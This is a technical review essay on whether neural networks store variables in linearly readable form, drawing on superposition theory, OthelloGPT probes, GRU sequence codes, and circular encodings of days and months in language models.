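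The class of functions that the remaining layers can compute shrinks towards the output. After the last layer, only normalization and the unembedding remain, and the log-odds between any two tokens are linear functions of the normalized vector. If readout were the main reason why networks encode variables linearly, we would expect linear structure to be clearest at the last layer and weaker in earlier layers, where the rest of the network can decode variables in more ways.

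### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published experiments show a different pattern. The often-cited theoretical results by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues (both 2024) concern only the vector that goes straight into the unembedding, so they prove nothing about earlier layers. Park and colleagues show how a concept that distinguishes pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", corresponds to a direction. Jiang and colleagues show that the softmax and the usual training loss promote linear structure in this vector.

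The experiments find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy about halfway through the network. Linear probes and steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behavior) work best in the middle layers for sentiment and political perspective. In one 28-layer model, they worked best at layer 15 for properties including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. The nonlinear representations in the survey came most often from the last layer.

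This does not contradict the theorems, which concern a different variable, the choice of the next token. A model may need to use the fact that a review is negative while computing the next word, and may no longer need a separate record of it once that word is determined. That could explain why sentiment fades towards the end, but not why it was linear in the middle, where the readers did not require linearity. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists both the role of depth and the reason for linearity as open problems.

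One finding in the survey suggests that the training data also affect whether a linear map works. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear map could turn a model's middle-layer vector for a subject into its last-layer vector for a related object. The map worked for relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and failed for those whose members occur together less often, such as companies and their CEOs. The architecture is the same for both kinds of relation, so it cannot explain the difference alone.

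### What linear access costs in dimensions

A weaker form of the readout argument is that networks could decode nonlinear encodings but rarely use them, because linear access takes fewer resources. Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative. Its assessment depends on which resources we count, because linear access saves layers and neurons but can take more dimensions.

Garg and colleagues worked out the cost in dimensions. In their setting the activation is a linear representation of m features,

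h = z_1 a_1 + … + z_m a_m

where a_i is the vector for feature i. Each value z_i lies between −1 and 1, and at most k of the values are nonzero on any input. They ask how many dimensions d the activation needs so that a decoder recovers every z_i to within an error ε, whichever k features are active. The table gives the answers with constant factors dropped, and works them out with natural logarithms for a million features of which 20 are active.

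| Decoder | Dimensions | m = 1,000,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear: enough | k · log(m/k) | 216 |
| Linear: enough | k² · log m | 5,526 |
| Linear: at least | (k² / log k) · log(m/k) | 1,445 |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. With suitable vectors a_i, this recovers the features exactly.

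The k² in the linear case comes from interference. A linear probe b_i for feature i outputs b_i · h, which contains a term z_j (b_i · a_j) for every other active feature j. In the worst case these terms all add up with the same sign, so each has to stay below about ε/k. If the feature vectors are random unit vectors and each serves as its own probe, the largest dot product between any two of them is about 2√(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives d = 4k² log m / ε².

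Garg and colleagues showed that choosing better vectors would not help much. Their proof applies a theorem to the matrix of all dot products b_i · a_j, which has rank at most d. If the diagonal entries are near 1 and d is small, some off-diagonal entry must be large. The same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features, so large entries must occur throughout the matrix. Some probe therefore picks up strong interference from at least 2k features, and at least k of these interfere with the same sign. An input that activates those k features makes the probe's error exceed ε.

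Between the linear and nonlinear bounds, a network can have a linear representation whose features are not linearly accessible. A linear alignment map that swaps feature i would have to read z_i with some fixed vector b_i, so the swap would also carry over interference from other features active in the source and the base.

### What a neuron adds

The lower bound still holds if each probe is a neuron, with a bias and an activation function. To show this, Garg and colleagues consider features that are either present or absent, and require only that a neuron's output be positive exactly when its feature is present. The output is then higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. If the activation function is increasing, the same is true of the linear read inside the neuron, so a threshold on that read also separates the two groups. Garg and colleagues prove that such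 thresholds need nearly k² dimensions too.

This result concerns a guarantee for all inputs. On average, a neuron can do much better than a linear probe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, never negative and rarely active, are stored in a single dimension as h = z_1 − z_2. When only one feature is active, the neurons ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) equal z_1 and z_2. They fail only when both features are active, which becomes negligible as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

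Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder could save. Their corollary does not cover gated neurons, which multiply two linear reads.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Whether the large gap between 216 and 5,526 matters depends on how reliable the decoder has to be. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features in advance, draws the feature vectors at random and asks for a high probability of success. The interference terms then usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, it is enough to have

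d = (2k / ε²) · log(2m / δ)

where δ is the allowed probability that any feature's error reaches ε. For a million features, 20 active ones, an error of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions. The random construction for all inputs needs about 88,000 dimensions at the same error. Many language models have residual streams wider than 3,060, and none comes close to 88,000.

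With constants dropped, linear decoding takes k · log m dimensions in the typical case, or 276 in the example, compared with 216 for nonlinear decoding. Nonlinear decoding gives the stronger guarantee, since it works for every combination of features. But training minimizes an average loss, so a network can make errors on rare combinations if they add little to that loss. By this standard, linear decoding needs few extra dimensions.

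Real features are not random, though. Features that often occur together could interfere far more or far less than Vompa assumes. Vompa also acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative.

### What nonlinear decoding costs in layers

A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so reducing the width from 5,526 to 216 would make each layer roughly 650 times smaller. With the same total number of weights, the network could have hundreds of times as many layers, and some of these could do the decoding. Reducing the width from 276 to 216 would allow only about 60% more layers.

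Known nonlinear decoders work in rounds. Iterative hard thresholding, for example, keeps an estimate of every feature. In each round it computes the activation these estimates would produce, subtracts that from the real activation, uses the difference to correct the estimates, and sets all but the k largest to zero. In the example, this requires a million estimates, but an MLP layer in a network of width 216 would have 864 neurons. Such a network could not hold the results even if it had enough layers to compute them. It would have to decode only the features it needed at that point, without first decoding everything that interferes with them. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a similar kind of iterative decoding, but it is unknown how far language models do so.

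Vompa's experiments with sparse autoencoders hint that language models might store some information this densely. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of feature vectors and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It normally finds the active features with one linear read and a threshold. When Vompa replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions made this way, the model's loss rose by 0.100. With a decoder that picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next, the loss rose by only 0.041. However, a decoder based on 16 rounds of iterative hard thresholding did worse than the single read, raising the loss by 0.132. Even the better result shows only that an outside decoder benefits from several rounds.

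A network also has to compute its features, and this limits how narrow it can be. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute the logical AND of many chosen pairs of features. The weights have to specify which pairs were chosen, and counting the possible choices shows that m′ outputs require on the order of m′ · log m′ bits of weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the width must therefore be at least about √(m′ · log m′), whatever decoder is used. For a million outputs this is roughly 3,700, ignoring constants. The bound applies to an architecture that can handle any choice of pairs, and a network for one particular choice might be smaller. Still, it suggests that a model which computes its features in a few layers cannot be narrow enough to benefit much from dense storage.

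Decoding over several layers also uses up depth that the model could use for other things. A commenter on the post *some costs of superposition* argues that a network has to unpack such a feature before using it, and so will represent it in a linearly readable form later anyway. That is likely for a variable that many later components need, but it is not always true. An MLP layer can decode a variable and use it in one step, as it did when it computed "V and c" without writing V to the stream.

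### Computing many functions in one layer

Linear access also lets the next computation use fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this most clearly, with a construction for an MLP layer that has to make the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features linearly accessible. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1), which takes about 500 billion neurons for a million features.

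Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. A neuron is active only if at least two features in its subset are present, and it contributes to many ANDs. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is present, a neuron outputs 0 unless its subset contains another feature that is present. Few features are present at a time, so this is rare, and averaging over many neurons keeps the error small.

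For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to read them along nearly orthogonal directions, and its width grows roughly as √m. Both growth rates apply to very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that the first is (log m)⁸, which for a million features is about 25 billion before constant factors.

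The construction needs more than a hyperplane that separates inputs where a feature is present from inputs where it is absent. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way when no MLP layer can make their AND separable. The gap between present and absent cases may be so small, compared with the variation within each group, that the layer cannot combine the two features. If linear reads recover both features to within a small error on every input, two neurons are enough to make their AND linearly accessible. The need to combine features is a better reason to expect accurate linear access than the claim that a component can use only linearly accessible features. This reason applies to variables that a network combines with many others, but not to variables that only one component needs.

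Even with linear access, computing in superposition requires extra layers. Each AND layer adds a little error, which could grow exponentially with depth, so Hänni and colleagues insert a nonlinear error-correction layer after each one. A circuit with L steps then takes 2L layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares this with Adler and Shavit's method, which avoids the buildup by applying a threshold after each stage to restore the exact values.

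Neither construction shows what training produces. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features separately. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the experimenters raised the error to a higher power, which penalizes large errors more, it learned a code in which features shared neurons. In the fourth-power version, which they traced in detail, each feature used five to seven neurons. The loss function, as well as the architecture, can therefore affect whether a network computes in superposition.

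### Is nonlinear storage fragile?

An informal argument, made without proof in online discussions among interpretability researchers, gives another reason for linear encodings. A model stores far more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so every read picks up interference. Interference affects a linear read in the same way whatever the feature's value is, but its effect on a nonlinear decoder depends on that value, so the same interference can do little harm in one case and a lot in another. On this view, superposition forces networks to store features linearly.

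The first part is correct. If interference adds a vector e to the activation h, a linear read changes by w · e, whatever h is. A decoder that squares its read turns an interference of 0.1 into an error of 0.11 when the correct read is 0.5, and 0.61 when it is 3. The zigzag code is far worse because each application of T can double an error. After twelve applications, a change of 0.0001 in x can change the result by 0.41. Vompa gives the example of a code that stores the k largest values with their positions in the list of features. This code is very compact, but one wrong position assigns a value to an unrelated feature.

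But other nonlinear decoders are robust. An interference of length 0.1 moves a point on a circle of radius 1 by at most 6 degrees, wherever the point is. A nonlinear decoder can even remove interference. Suppose a linear read y should be 0 or 1 but is off by up to 0.3. Then

2.5 · (ReLU(y − 0.3) − ReLU(y − 0.7))

is exactly 0 or 1, whereas a linear function would pass the error on. Hänni and colleagues mention experiments in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations hardly affected its output, and regard this as weak evidence that the model corrects errors in some such way. What makes an encoding fragile is how steeply its decoder responds to small changes. Linear reads can be steep too, if they need large weights to pick out a small difference.

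The argument also assumes that interference is harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can help when features are correlated. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together received similar vectors, so the presence of "December" helped the decoder reconstruct "Christmas". This arrangement was more common in narrow networks and under weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. If each word is stored along its own vector of length one and ReLUs remove the interference, the squared weights add up to about the number of words. For a linear projection onto the main patterns in the data, they add up to only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay can therefore favour linear access even if nonlinear storage is no more fragile.

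This setup would be good for testing the fragility argument, because the experimenters know every feature. They could turn off weight decay, give the decoder several layers instead of one, and vary the noise in the compressed vector and the number of words per passage. They would then measure the share of words that a linear decoder recovers about as well as the trained decoder does. If the argument is right, this share should rise with noise and with the number of words, even though the trained decoder can use nonlinear codes.

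A second test could use Saurez and colleagues' division task. A linear probe mostly failed to read their transformer's encoding, but the network was trained on only one task, so there was perhaps little interference. If the same network were trained on many unrelated tasks at once, their variables would have to share the stream. If the fragility argument is right, the probe's accuracy should then rise towards that of the network's final MLP.

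In a trained language model, an experimenter could compare a variable that is linearly accessible with one that is not, such as an angle on a circle. The experimenter would add the vectors of unrelated features to the activations, scaled to the same size relative to the part that encodes each variable, and measure how reliably the later layers recover each one. If they recover both equally well, fragility does not explain why the model encodes one of them linearly.

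## Encodings found in trained networks

A transformer can use variables that no linear function recovers, but that does not mean training produces such encodings. The best evidence on whether it does comes from networks in which researchers have identified what the activations store, shown by intervention that later components use it, and worked out at least partly how those components read it.

### Colour and turn in Othello

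In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the board. To test whether its activations still encoded the board, they trained probes on them to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes classified between 62% and 75% of the squares correctly, depending on the layer, and probes with a hidden layer up to 98.7%.

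Even an accuracy of 75% overstates how well the linear probes identified colour. On average over a game, about 47% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the colour of the others is right about 73% of the time.

Kenneth Li and colleagues also showed that the model uses its representation of the board. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified a disc as the other colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the changed board, so the transformer appeared to be reading a nonlinear encoding.

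Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels. Instead of black and white, their linear probes had to distinguish "mine" from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The accuracy rose to 99% by the middle layers. Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns, so the two sets of labels are related as follows:

| Turn | Disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| odd | mine | black |
| odd | yours | white |
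| even | mine | white |
| even | yours | black |

If m is 1 for "mine" and t is 1 on odd turns, a disc is white exactly when m XOR t is 1. No linear function of m and t equals m XOR t, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. OthelloGPT does not need to compute a disc's color, because the rules depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

The "mine" and "yours" directions also work in interventions. When Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer to flip a disc, the model made 0.10 errors on average in predicting the legal moves of the changed board, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based method and 2.72 without any intervention. No fixed vector could do the same for colour, because turning a black disc white requires pushing towards "yours" on odd turns and towards "mine" on even turns.

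The model's attention heads suggest how it obtains these variables. Some heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves. This requires comparing the parity of two turn numbers, which an attention score can do because it multiplies two linear reads. First-layer heads also pass on which squares players have used, and a linear probe recognizes empty squares with 98.9% accuracy directly after these heads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work even in a single-layer OthelloGPT.

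Late in the game, OthelloGPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes recover the whole board, so it may also use a shortcut. Changing the encoded board still changed its moves at this point in the game.

The Othello case shows that the success of a nonlinear probe does not establish that an encoding is nonlinear. It also shows how researchers can keep claiming that an encoding is linear after a test fails, since they can always look for another variable that is encoded linearly. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. Whether changing the variable is justified therefore depends on which one later components use. In Othello, the rules, the interventions and the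 attention patterns all give independent reason to prefer "mine" and "yours".

### Order stored as magnitude

Relabelling has not removed the nonlinearity in a much simpler task. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and keep a single state vector h. After each symbol, the state becomes

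h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

where u_t is a proposed new state and the gate z_t, with entries between 0 and 1, determines how much of it to write. When the network starts repeating, everything it remembers about the sequence is in one vector.

Csordás and colleagues first used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a linear subspace for each position. They then looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, and finally tried an intervention based on magnitude. The table shows how often the network repeated the intended sequence after an intervention.

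| Width of h | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeat 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they clearly store the symbols. They use one direction per symbol and show its position by the size of the vector. A small model that Csordás and colleagues built by hand makes the decoding easy to follow. Each symbol enters the state at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. If a and b are perpendicular vectors of length one, the sequence b, a, b gives

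h = b + 0.4a + 0.16b = 1.16b + 0.4a

The network then repeats the sequence in three steps:

1. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix. The score for b is the highest, so the network outputs b.
2. The network receives this b as its next input and subtracts it from the state at scale 1, which leaves 0.4a + 0.16b. Now a has the highest score.
3. The network subtracts 0.4a. Only 0.16b is left, so it outputs b again.

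This works for sequences of any length, apart from rounding errors, because the scales of all later symbols add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 2/3 of the current symbol's scale. In the trained networks, the scales fall because gates close gradually over the sequence. In the largest networks, different entries of the gate instead close sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace.

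No linear function of h recovers the third symbol of this sequence. The coefficient 1.16 combines the first b with the third symbol, so a decoder must identify and remove the first b before it can recover the third symbol. At width 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of whole sequences, an MLP probe recovered 4%, and a newly trained GRU decoder that received its own previous outputs recovered 98%.

The gates and output layer of a GRU also begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, but the premises about linear reads hold only in part, because the network also multiplies the state entry by entry with the gates' values. The output layer, which picks each symbol, is a linear read followed by a softmax, yet training produced an encoding from which no single linear read can decode the whole sequence. The encoding still depended on how well the network could read it. When Csordás and colleagues trained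 networks that did not receive their own outputs, those of width 64 stored pairs of symbols in linear subspaces. Interventions on these subspaces worked 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. The linear search can therefore succeed at that width, so its failure on the other networks was probably not a failure of optimization.

The case for a nonlinear encoding in the small networks depends on both the success of the magnitude intervention and the failure of the linear methods. The intervention's success alone would be weaker evidence. The intervention adds the difference between two learned symbol vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for the position, and it also worked on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position.

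Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, but they tested only GRUs. Transformers need them less, because they keep a vector for every token and attention can go back to each one, so the sequence does not have to fit into one state. A GRU also removes one symbol after another by overwriting its state at every step with the same weights. In a transformer that generates text, the residual streams of earlier tokens do not change, so any such removal would have to happen in the new token's stream, across a fixed number of layers. Normalization would not prevent it, because dividing a vector by its length leaves the ratio of 1.16 to 0.4 unchanged.

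### Circles for days and months

In language models, the best-known encodings that are not single directions are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for them with sparse autoencoders in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Because a sparse autoencoder tends to split a circle into many feature vectors, each active on part of it, they grouped vectors with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructs. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also has circles for days and months.

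To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the activations to points on a circle, replaced the prompt's point with the point for a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation, especially for days. The later layers could therefore identify the day from just two coordinates. When the researchers tried points at other distances from the center, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

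A linear alignment map can swap the plane containing the circle of days, even though no linear function of the plane's two coordinates gives the angle. But the intervention does not show how the model then uses the angle. GPT-2 has the same circles but solves only 8 of the 49 problems about days. A natural guess is that models that do solve them add two days to Monday by rotating its point two sevenths of a turn.

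### How a language model adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this guess on Llama 3.1-8B. They found that for "six months after August", the model instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A circle of months is not reliably present at that token until layers 22 to 25.

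Distributed alignment search located the variables. Just before this MLP, eight-dimensional subspaces for the month in the question and the number of months to add gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the month in the question fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer reached an IIA of 100%.

Feucht and colleagues showed that the intermediate result is an ordinary number by swapping the relevant subspace between different tasks. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, over 60% of swaps made an addition prompt produce the expected sum, if answers too large by exactly 100 are counted. Month questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers after the swap. The model often computed the correct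 sum even when its answer was wrong, as on questions such as "twenty months after October", where it failed to turn 30 into a month.

The numbers themselves have a curved encoding. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral, or helix. The simplest version has one straight axis and one circle:

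h = a·e0 + cos(2πa/10)·e1 + sin(2πa/10)·e2

where a is the number and e0, e1 and e2 are perpendicular directions. The axis makes a linearly accessible, as long as noise does not blur neighbouring numbers. The circle shows the last digit, which no linear function of these coordinates gives. So "not a linear function of the activation" is true of the last digit but not of the number as a whole. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, note that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix much as Engels and colleagues tested the circles, by writing points on it directly into the activations.

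In Llama 3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Such a code suits addition because of the identity

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T)·cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T)·sin(2πb/T)

and a similar one for the sine. The right-hand side contains only products of linear reads. Llama's gated MLP can approximate these products without ever recovering a or b. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that do the adding for months, days, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups that each handle one period.

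Circles fitted to plain addition could also be used to steer the answers about months, days and hours, but only with points placed at ten times their usual distance from the center. These circles may therefore contain only part of the information that the later layers use.

### Curves that come from the data

Why do these variables lie on curves at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the curves to the training text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues worked out the consequences for word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such frequencies. The inner product of two vectors approximates how much more often than chance the words occur together. If this depends only on the distance between the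 months, each row of the table of frequencies is a shifted copy of the row above. The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves, so a month at position x, which runs from −1 to 1 over the year, gets the coordinates

a_1 cos(πx), a_1 sin(πx), a_2 cos(2πx), a_2 sin(2πx), …

up to a common factor. If the frequencies fall exponentially with distance, a_n is close to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ measures how slowly they fall. The first pair is the largest and gives the circle. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half that size and adds ripples. Historical years follow a similar curve that does not close.

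The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together, because seasonal words such as "ski" were enough to put the months in order. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also closely match those in language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a spherical code that researchers had found for celestial objects in large language models.

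These embedding models have no attention heads or MLP layers, so we don't need to appeal to how transformer layers read to explain the circle or why it lies in a subspace. The theory also explains how a variable can lie on a curve and still be linearly accessible. With only the first pair, the best linear function explains 61% of the variance in x. Each further pair adds a term of the Fourier series for x, and ten pairs explain 94%. Karkada and colleagues confirmed on embeddings trained on Wikipedia that linear probes recover years more accurately when the probes include more components.

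They cite a related finding by Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied how a language model decides when to break a line of text. The model keeps a count of characters along a rippled curve and uses the curve's shape in the decision. An attention head can compare two numbers in this format without straightening the curve. Suppose that one token stores the line width w and another the character count c, each as N pairs of cosines and sines with longest period L. If W_QᵀW_K rotates each pair by the right angle, the score between the tokens is proportional to

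cos(2π(w − c − δ)/L) + cos(4π(w − c − δ)/L) + … + cos(2πN(w − c − δ)/L)

which is highest when the line has exactly δ characters left. The ripples make this comparison sharper. With L = 100 and a single pair, an error of one character lowers the score by 0.2%. With ten pairs of equal size it lowers the score by about 7%.

### Is there a nonlinear variable in a language model?

These cases can be used to test the statement by Geiger, Harding and Icard that no causal variable in a pretrained language model is known to have a nonlinear representation. They knew of OthelloGPT, the GRUs and the circles when they wrote it. OthelloGPT and the GRUs are not pretrained language models, and Geiger et al. classed the circles as multidimensional linear features.

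Lee and colleagues instead list the circles and spirals as counterexamples to a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction. Engels and colleagues accept both descriptions, since their circles lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace with more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace such disagreements to the kind of object a claim is about. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns a plane into another plane, so a claim that a variable occupies a certain plane stays meaningful, whatever curve the points form within it. The same standard is appropriate for linear alignment maps, where a counterexample would be a variable that a simple nonlinear map can isolate but no linear map can.

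By this standard, most of the work from 2026 supports the statement. Linear maps isolated the variables in Llama's addition, and in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the curves lie in linear subspaces. Wurgaft and colleagues report results closer to a counterexample. They averaged Llama 3.1-8B's activations for each answer to questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's prediction passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours on the straight line. On average, the outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to those the model ordinarily produces than the outputs along the straight line were.

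This is good evidence that the straight line between two activations can pass through states the model never uses. It is not evidence against linear swaps, because the straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, and an interchange intervention moves the activation directly from one endpoint to the other. If a subspace contains the whole curve and no other variable, swapping it puts the activation on the curve, however bent the curve is.

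Curvature matters when a surface encodes two variables. Wurgaft and colleagues also gave a language model long sequences of words from a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, where each word stood for one square. The activations formed a roughly hemispherical sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted column but hardly affected the row, and moving along the other did the reverse.

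A linear swap cannot do this exactly on such a sheet. In a simple version, column x and row y each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the activation is (x, y, x² + y²). The base is the central square, with activation (0, 0, 0), and the swap should change only the column. The sources (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) have the same row as the base, so they should replace it completely, and P has to leave both vectors unchanged. Adding them gives P(0, 0, 2) = (0, 0, 2). The sources (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1) have the same column as the base, so they should change nothing, and P has to send both to zero. Adding these gives P(0, 0, 2) = 0, a contradiction. The swap fails because the height of the sheet depends on both variables, and a linear map cannot separate their contributions.

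But this may not affect the model's output. If later layers don't use the height, swapping x alone will still give the right output, just as a linear swap worked for XOR when the neurons used only a + b. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved paths with straight ones but did not search for the best linear subspace for each coordinate. They also changed the model's outputs directly, rather than the intermediate variables of an algorithm, which they name as a limitation. The grid is therefore a promising candidate, but not yet a known example.

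The circles that Engels and colleagues found raise a similar possibility. In GPT-2, the circle's radius grows with a third coordinate that measures intensity, so the points form a cone. Replacing the base's coordinates in the plane of the circle with the source's changes the day but also copies the source's radius, which no longer matches the base's intensity. It is unknown whether any later component uses the radius.

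### What a linear search would have missed

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the work they cite on arithmetic, factual recall, syntax and other tasks assumes that linear maps can identify the causal structure if it exists. Such work can show that many variables have linear encodings, but it provides much weaker evidence about how many do not. When a linear search fails in a language model, the network may not use the proposed algorithm, the variable may be at another layer or token, or the search may have settled on a poor solution. A nonlinear encoding is just another possible explanation, and researchers have little reason to pursue it.

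Csordás and colleagues could pursue it because their task was simple. They knew the networks had to store every symbol, they had a control on which the linear search succeeded, and they could read the falling scales from the gates. Researchers studying a language model normally have none of this, and have to guess even which algorithm the model uses.

A linear search can also succeed when the encoding is nonlinear. Feucht and colleagues usually got their best results with the largest subspaces they allowed. That is harmless if the subspace holds only one variable, but a large one can also hold two variables in a form that no linear map separates. An experimenter who tests only whether swapping the whole subspace gives the right answer will not notice this. Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness, because they split a circle into separate vectors. Engels and colleagues do not know whether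 they found few interpretable shapes because few exist or because their method misses them.

Nonlinear tools err in the other direction, as the colour probes for OthelloGPT show. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest fitting curves and surfaces to ordinary activations and using positions on them as causal variables. The fitted shape restricts the map, which should help rule out the trivial solutions that Sutter and colleagues describe. So far, however, experimenters have had to know in advance how the concept's values are related, for example that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

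An experimenter could use the grid task to test directly whether a linear map is enough, by training linear alignment maps of every dimension to swap the column while leaving the row unchanged, and comparing them with swaps along the fitted sheet on new pairs of squares. Clearly better results from the sheet would be strong evidence for a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, provided the linear search succeeded on a control model with a flat grid. If some linear map did equally well, the curvature would be real but irrelevant to the components that read the grid.

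## What the argument justifies for alignment maps

An experimenter must choose a class of alignment maps before knowing how a network encodes its variables. The readout argument does not settle this choice, because transformer layers can use variables that are not linearly accessible. A better reason to use linear maps is that they limit how much of an algorithm's computation an intervention can do in place of the network.

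### What a swap adds to the computation

If we leave out normalization, a later read with matrix W gives the following result after a linear swap:

Wh′ = Wh_base + WP(h_source − h_base)

The second term is the entire change made by the swap, and it depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. If the same difference should have opposite effects in two contexts, the later layers have to produce those effects. With a nonlinear map φ, the change can depend on both activations in any way, so φ can compute the algorithm's answer and write it into the activation.

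A circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how this happens. In the hierarchical equality task, suppose a layer stores two bits, L and Y. L is 1 if x1 equals x2, and Y is the final answer, which an earlier layer has computed directly from the four objects. Later layers output Y and ignore L. Neither bit stores the right equality, but it can be computed from them, because x3 equals x4 exactly when L and Y are the same. The map that sends (L, Y) to L and "L equals Y" therefore gives each variable of the two-equality algorithm its own coordinate. When an experimenter swaps the left equality, the inverse of the map combines the new value with the old right equality and stores the resulting answer in Y. All interventions succeed because the map compares the two equalities, which the later layers never do.

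A linear swap of L fails here for the same reason as the swap of V before the MLP layer. Making the left equality false should lower Y if the right equality is true and raise Y if the right equality is false, but a linear swap makes the same change in both cases whenever source and base have the same Y. This failure is the correct result if we want to know whether the network itself combines the two equalities after this layer. But linear swaps can also fail when the network does combine two bits later, as with the MLP that computed an exclusive or from both pairs of neurons.

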